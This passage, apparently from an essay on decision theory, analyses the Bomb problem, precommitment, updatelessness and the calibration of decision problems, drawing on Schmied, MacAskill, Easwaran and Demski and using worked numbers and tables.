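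An updateful agent who has made no commitments sees the bomb, goes right, pays $100 and lives. She does this whether she reasons causally or evidentially, because she already knows what is in the box. An updateful agent with precommitments only for dealing with drivers and blackmailers does the same. An agent who committed to every good policy at once before the predictor made its prediction must go left, so if she is the one person in 10²⁴ who sees a bomb, she dies. If she reasons causally and made the commitment only after the prediction, it doesn't apply here, and she goes right.

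In Schmied's version, taking the right box means spending a few hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. His agent weeps, reaches for the right box, finds that he can't take it, and takes the bomb because he is loyal to his past self. Schmied thinks people can bind themselves psychologically, much as someone can decide in the evening to get up early. He admits that whether anyone could keep such a promise when facing death is an empirical question.

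In the desert, a resolution that held half the time was worth half as much as a perfect one, but in Bomb an unreliable promise could be worse than none. Suppose an agent keeps her promise to go left only half the time. If the predictor can foresee each occasion on which she will break it, she pays $50 on average and survives. But if she breaks it at random, his predictions are no better than chance. He then puts the bomb on the left half the time, and she goes left on half of those occasions, so she has a 25% chance of dying.

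### How sure she would have to be

An agent who is certain she would go left but sees a bomb anyway should wonder whether the story is true. Schmied says that in real life she should rethink all her assumptions and consider whether she has gone mad, but he rules this out by stipulating her beliefs.

Suppose that, before seeing the bomb, she thought there was a one in a billion chance of a prankster who puts a bomb in the left box whatever people would do. Once she sees a bomb, the prankster is 10¹⁵ times as likely as a mistake by the predictor. An updateless agent doesn't use this observation, but her policy must account for the prankster. At one in a billion, he adds only one cent to the average loss from going left, so she still goes left. If the chance of a prankster is above one in 100,000, the average loss exceeds $100, and she goes right.

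Few people could be 99.999% sure that the story about the dead predictor and his boxes was true, so an updateless agent with ordinary doubts would also pay the $100. The Bomb problem is more useful for working out what a theory implies than for showing how its followers would be harmed.

### The objection from certainty

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls guaranteed payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring her should choose the better one. In the Bomb problem, she can see that taking the left box will kill her and taking the right box will cost $100, yet FDT recommends the left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* both reply to him. The second emphasises that the prediction depends on the agent's own decision procedure. If her procedure outputs "left",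 the predictor will almost certainly have expected that and put no bomb in the left box.

The case is hard because the agent can see the bomb. If the predictor were perfect, nobody who would go left could see one. The case therefore relies on the predictor's tiny error rate, and people disagree about whether an error that has already happened should still be given a probability of one in 10²⁴. MacAskill thinks the agent should decide based on what she now knows. Defenders of FDT think going left is still a good policy and that she has been extraordinarily unlucky.

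Schwarz isn't persuaded by how well left-takers do on average, because decision theorists have long accepted that irrationality can sometimes be rewarded. Going left, like refusing to pay $1 to escape ruin, may be an insane act even if it is beneficial to be disposed to do it. He also objects that FDT requires an agent to suppose that her decision procedure has an output it doesn't have. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, that supposition is logically impossible, and it is unclear what would follow from it.

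The great commitment partly avoids this second objection. Before the forecast, an agent can ask what would happen if she promised to go left or promised to go right, and she could actually make either promise. Schmied admits that the agent may still need difficult suppositions when another party is similar to her but not an exact copy.

Schmied also lets Schwarz keep the word "irrational". Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to act as they would have committed themselves to act, recommends the same choices but calls them rational. A reader on LessWrong didn't want to give up the word "rational" before anyone had ruled out a more elegant account of rationality. Schmied thinks FDT is closer to the truth, and offers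 his version as a way for FDT's critics to accept its practical advice.

Other readers accepted the advice only up to a point. One would pay a few hundred dollars to keep a past self's promise but wouldn't burn to death for it, and accepted having to clean up glitter more often as a result. Another found one-boxing easy but doubted they could take the bomb, and suggested that uncertainty about decision theories might explain the difference.

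The numbers support that explanation. If a causal reasoner facing a 99% accurate predictor takes one box in Newcomb's problem, she gives up $1,000 if CDT is right and gains an expected $979,000 if its rivals are. If dollars are comparable across the theories, she should take one box as long as she gives the rivals more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. Once she sees the bomb, going left gains her $100 if updatelessness is right and loses her $10 million if it isn't, so she would have to be more than 99.999% sure of updatelessness to go left.

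### Judging acts and procedures separately

Commenting on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued that CDT and FDT are both right because they answer different questions. In his view, CDT evaluates acts by what they would bring about, and FDT does the same for whole decision-making algorithms, or plans for an entire life. The best algorithm sometimes produces an act that isn't the best one available, just as following the best moral rule sometimes means doing less good than one could. In the Bomb problem, the best algorithm goes left even though going right is the best act. Easwaran says he has made this point in academic papers, including *Tickles, iteration, and habits*, written with Levinstein and Shear (2026).

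MacAskill reaches a similar position with what he calls global CDT, which applies the causal test to characters as well as acts. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Schmied objects that this fails when the stranger uses a digit of pi that the agent already knows. The alternative digit was then never possible, so even a causal evaluation of her dispositions gives it no weight.

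Yudkowsky rejected Easwaran's description of FDT. He says the theory takes an agent's algorithm as fixed and is used to work out what the algorithm should output, not whether the agent should replace it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* maintains that decision theories are about which choices are sensible, and that how to program an AI is a separate subject. A reader complained that this distinction wins the argument by definition.

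Separating the two questions suits the hybrid, because she can choose her commitments by their effects and still judge each later act by its effects. It helps less for someone who has made a promise she could still break. If the rational act is to go right, she has the same difficulty as a hitchhiker who relies on resolve alone.

### How a whole procedure fares in a problem

Demski's *Coherent Care* rejects the division. He thinks it depends on describing a decision problem too narrowly, as a "decision-point", which consists of an agent's beliefs at one moment and the acts available to her. A decision procedure is a function that assigns an act to every decision-point. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. In a later wording, it also returns a utility. The result may depend on what the procedure would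 do at several decision-points, but not on its source code.

The Bomb problem fits this definition. It first queries the procedure for its choice on observing a bomb in the left box. With probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴, it leaves that box empty if the answer is "left" and puts a bomb there if the answer is "right". Otherwise, it does the opposite. It then runs the procedure on the box's actual contents and carries out its choice. A procedure that answers "left" loses 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average, and one that answers "right" loses $100. If decision theorists judge procedures by their average results, "left" is the better answer.

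To keep these comparisons fair, Demski requires the problem to be observation-calibrated for the procedure. This means that whenever the problem presents an observation o, the beliefs it supplies match the true probabilities given o when the agent uses that procedure. The condition doesn't apply to observations with probability zero. Demski also requires that the problem tie each request for a decision to an observation and that the agent keep no memory between requests.

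The smoking lesion problem fails this test for a CDT agent. She knows that agents like her smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so she can't consistently believe that smoking is evidence of cancer for them. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticise a procedure for its choice in a problem that misdescribes its situation. The Bomb problem passes the test because someone who would go left can consistently believe that she sees a bomb only when the predictor has erred. Her death counts against her procedure, but only with a weight of 10⁻²⁴.

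A stricter condition, subjective-state calibration, is more favourable to updating. It requires an agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the runs in which she has them, including those in which the predictor only imagines her. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by running her decision procedure. If she would go left, she seems to see a bomb in every run, but the bomb is real in only one run in 10²⁴. She should therefore think she is almost certainly inside his forecast, and can go left while updating fully. If she would go right, she also seems to see a bomb in every run, but nearly every run contains a real one, so she has good reason to keep going right. Each habit gives an agent who has it reason to keep it, and a commitment made beforehand could select the cheaper one.

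Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, including those in which a predictor imagines an agent seeing something false. He argues that under observation calibration, updatelessness is optimal and agents should pay in counterfactual mugging. He says he might be persuaded that the two conditions can describe the same problems.

David Lewis, a founder of CDT, argued that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know themselves. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build such ignorance into an agent. But he grants that calibration is often unrealistic, because agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances. Such mistakes matter in the Bomb problem, where being wrong about the predictor once in 100,000 cases is enough to reverse the best policy.

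Demski's other argument is that an agent consists of many decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't set them against one another. One could make this precise by requiring that no other procedure be better for some of the agent's decision-points and worse for none. Going right doesn't obviously violate this rule. The agent who sees a bomb wants to go right, and the agent who sees an empty box takes it for free under either procedure. Only the agent who hasn't yet looked would object, and she has no decision to make in the Bomb problem. Demski leaves room for agents who care only about the world they are actually in, and says he hasn't fully worked out this part of his account.

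He also admits that updatelessness has a drawback. Each observation-calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. The problem specifies only the agent's beliefs after her observation, while an updateless choice also needs the prior. Somebody must therefore supply that prior and decide, for example, which mathematical truths it should include. CDT and EDT need no prior beyond what the decision-point contains, though CDT also needs causal information.

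The great commitment uses the agent's beliefs when she makes it as its prior. To consult that prior years later, she must have kept a record of it or be able to reconstruct it. A hybrid with a few targeted commitments can calculate what each should require when she makes it, and afterward needs to remember only those requirements.

### How wide a promise can grow

A commenter on Schmied's essay proposed a middle option between a list of commitments and one blanket commitment. He would judge different choices by different dispositions, each based on what he knew at some critical point in his life, because nobody could check every choice against every course the universe might have taken. Schmied answered that the blanket commitment can stay vague until a situation arises, whereas separate dispositions will fail in situations nobody anticipated.

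An agent can also widen her promise without making it unlimited. For example, she could promise to do whatever she would have committed to, as long as keeping the promise can't cost her more than $10,000. The table assumes that any forecast comes after her promise:

| Commitment | Bomb problem | Unforeseen kind of blackmail over a $1,000 secret | Coin she saw land heads before promising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
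| A list of foreseen situations | Goes right | Pays | Keeps her $100 |
| Blanket promise with a $10,000 limit | Goes right | Refuses | Keeps her $100 |
| Blanket promise without a limit | Goes left | Refuses | Keeps her $100 |
| Full updatelessness | Goes left | Refuses | Pays $100 |

Once the hybrid agent removes the limit on her precommitments, she becomes an agent that selects policies, because no later observation can release her from the policy that looked best when she promised. From then on, she differs from a fully updateless agent only in what she already knew when she made the promise.

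The limit is useful because mistakes do much more harm in some situations than in others. Suppose she applies her promise when she thinks somebody has predicted her, and let e be the probability that she is wrong, judged before she sees what he has done. If she gains g on average when she is right and loses m when she is wrong, the promise is worth keeping only if e is below g / (g + m).

| Situation | Average gain if somebody predicted her | Loss if nobody did | Highest tolerable error rate |
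| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying a rescuer | $799,100 | $1,000 | 99.9% |
| Refusing a demand for $100 | $45 | $900 | 4.8% |
| Taking the box with the bomb | $100 | $10 million | 0.001% |

If she thinks she has a one in a million chance of ever facing a real Bomb problem, the limit costs her a hundredth of a cent on average. If she has the same chance of mistaking an ordinary bomb for part of such a problem, the limit saves her $10 on average. She may want a higher limit, or a separate commitment, for rivals she can foresee, such as the driver who loads his car with petrol.
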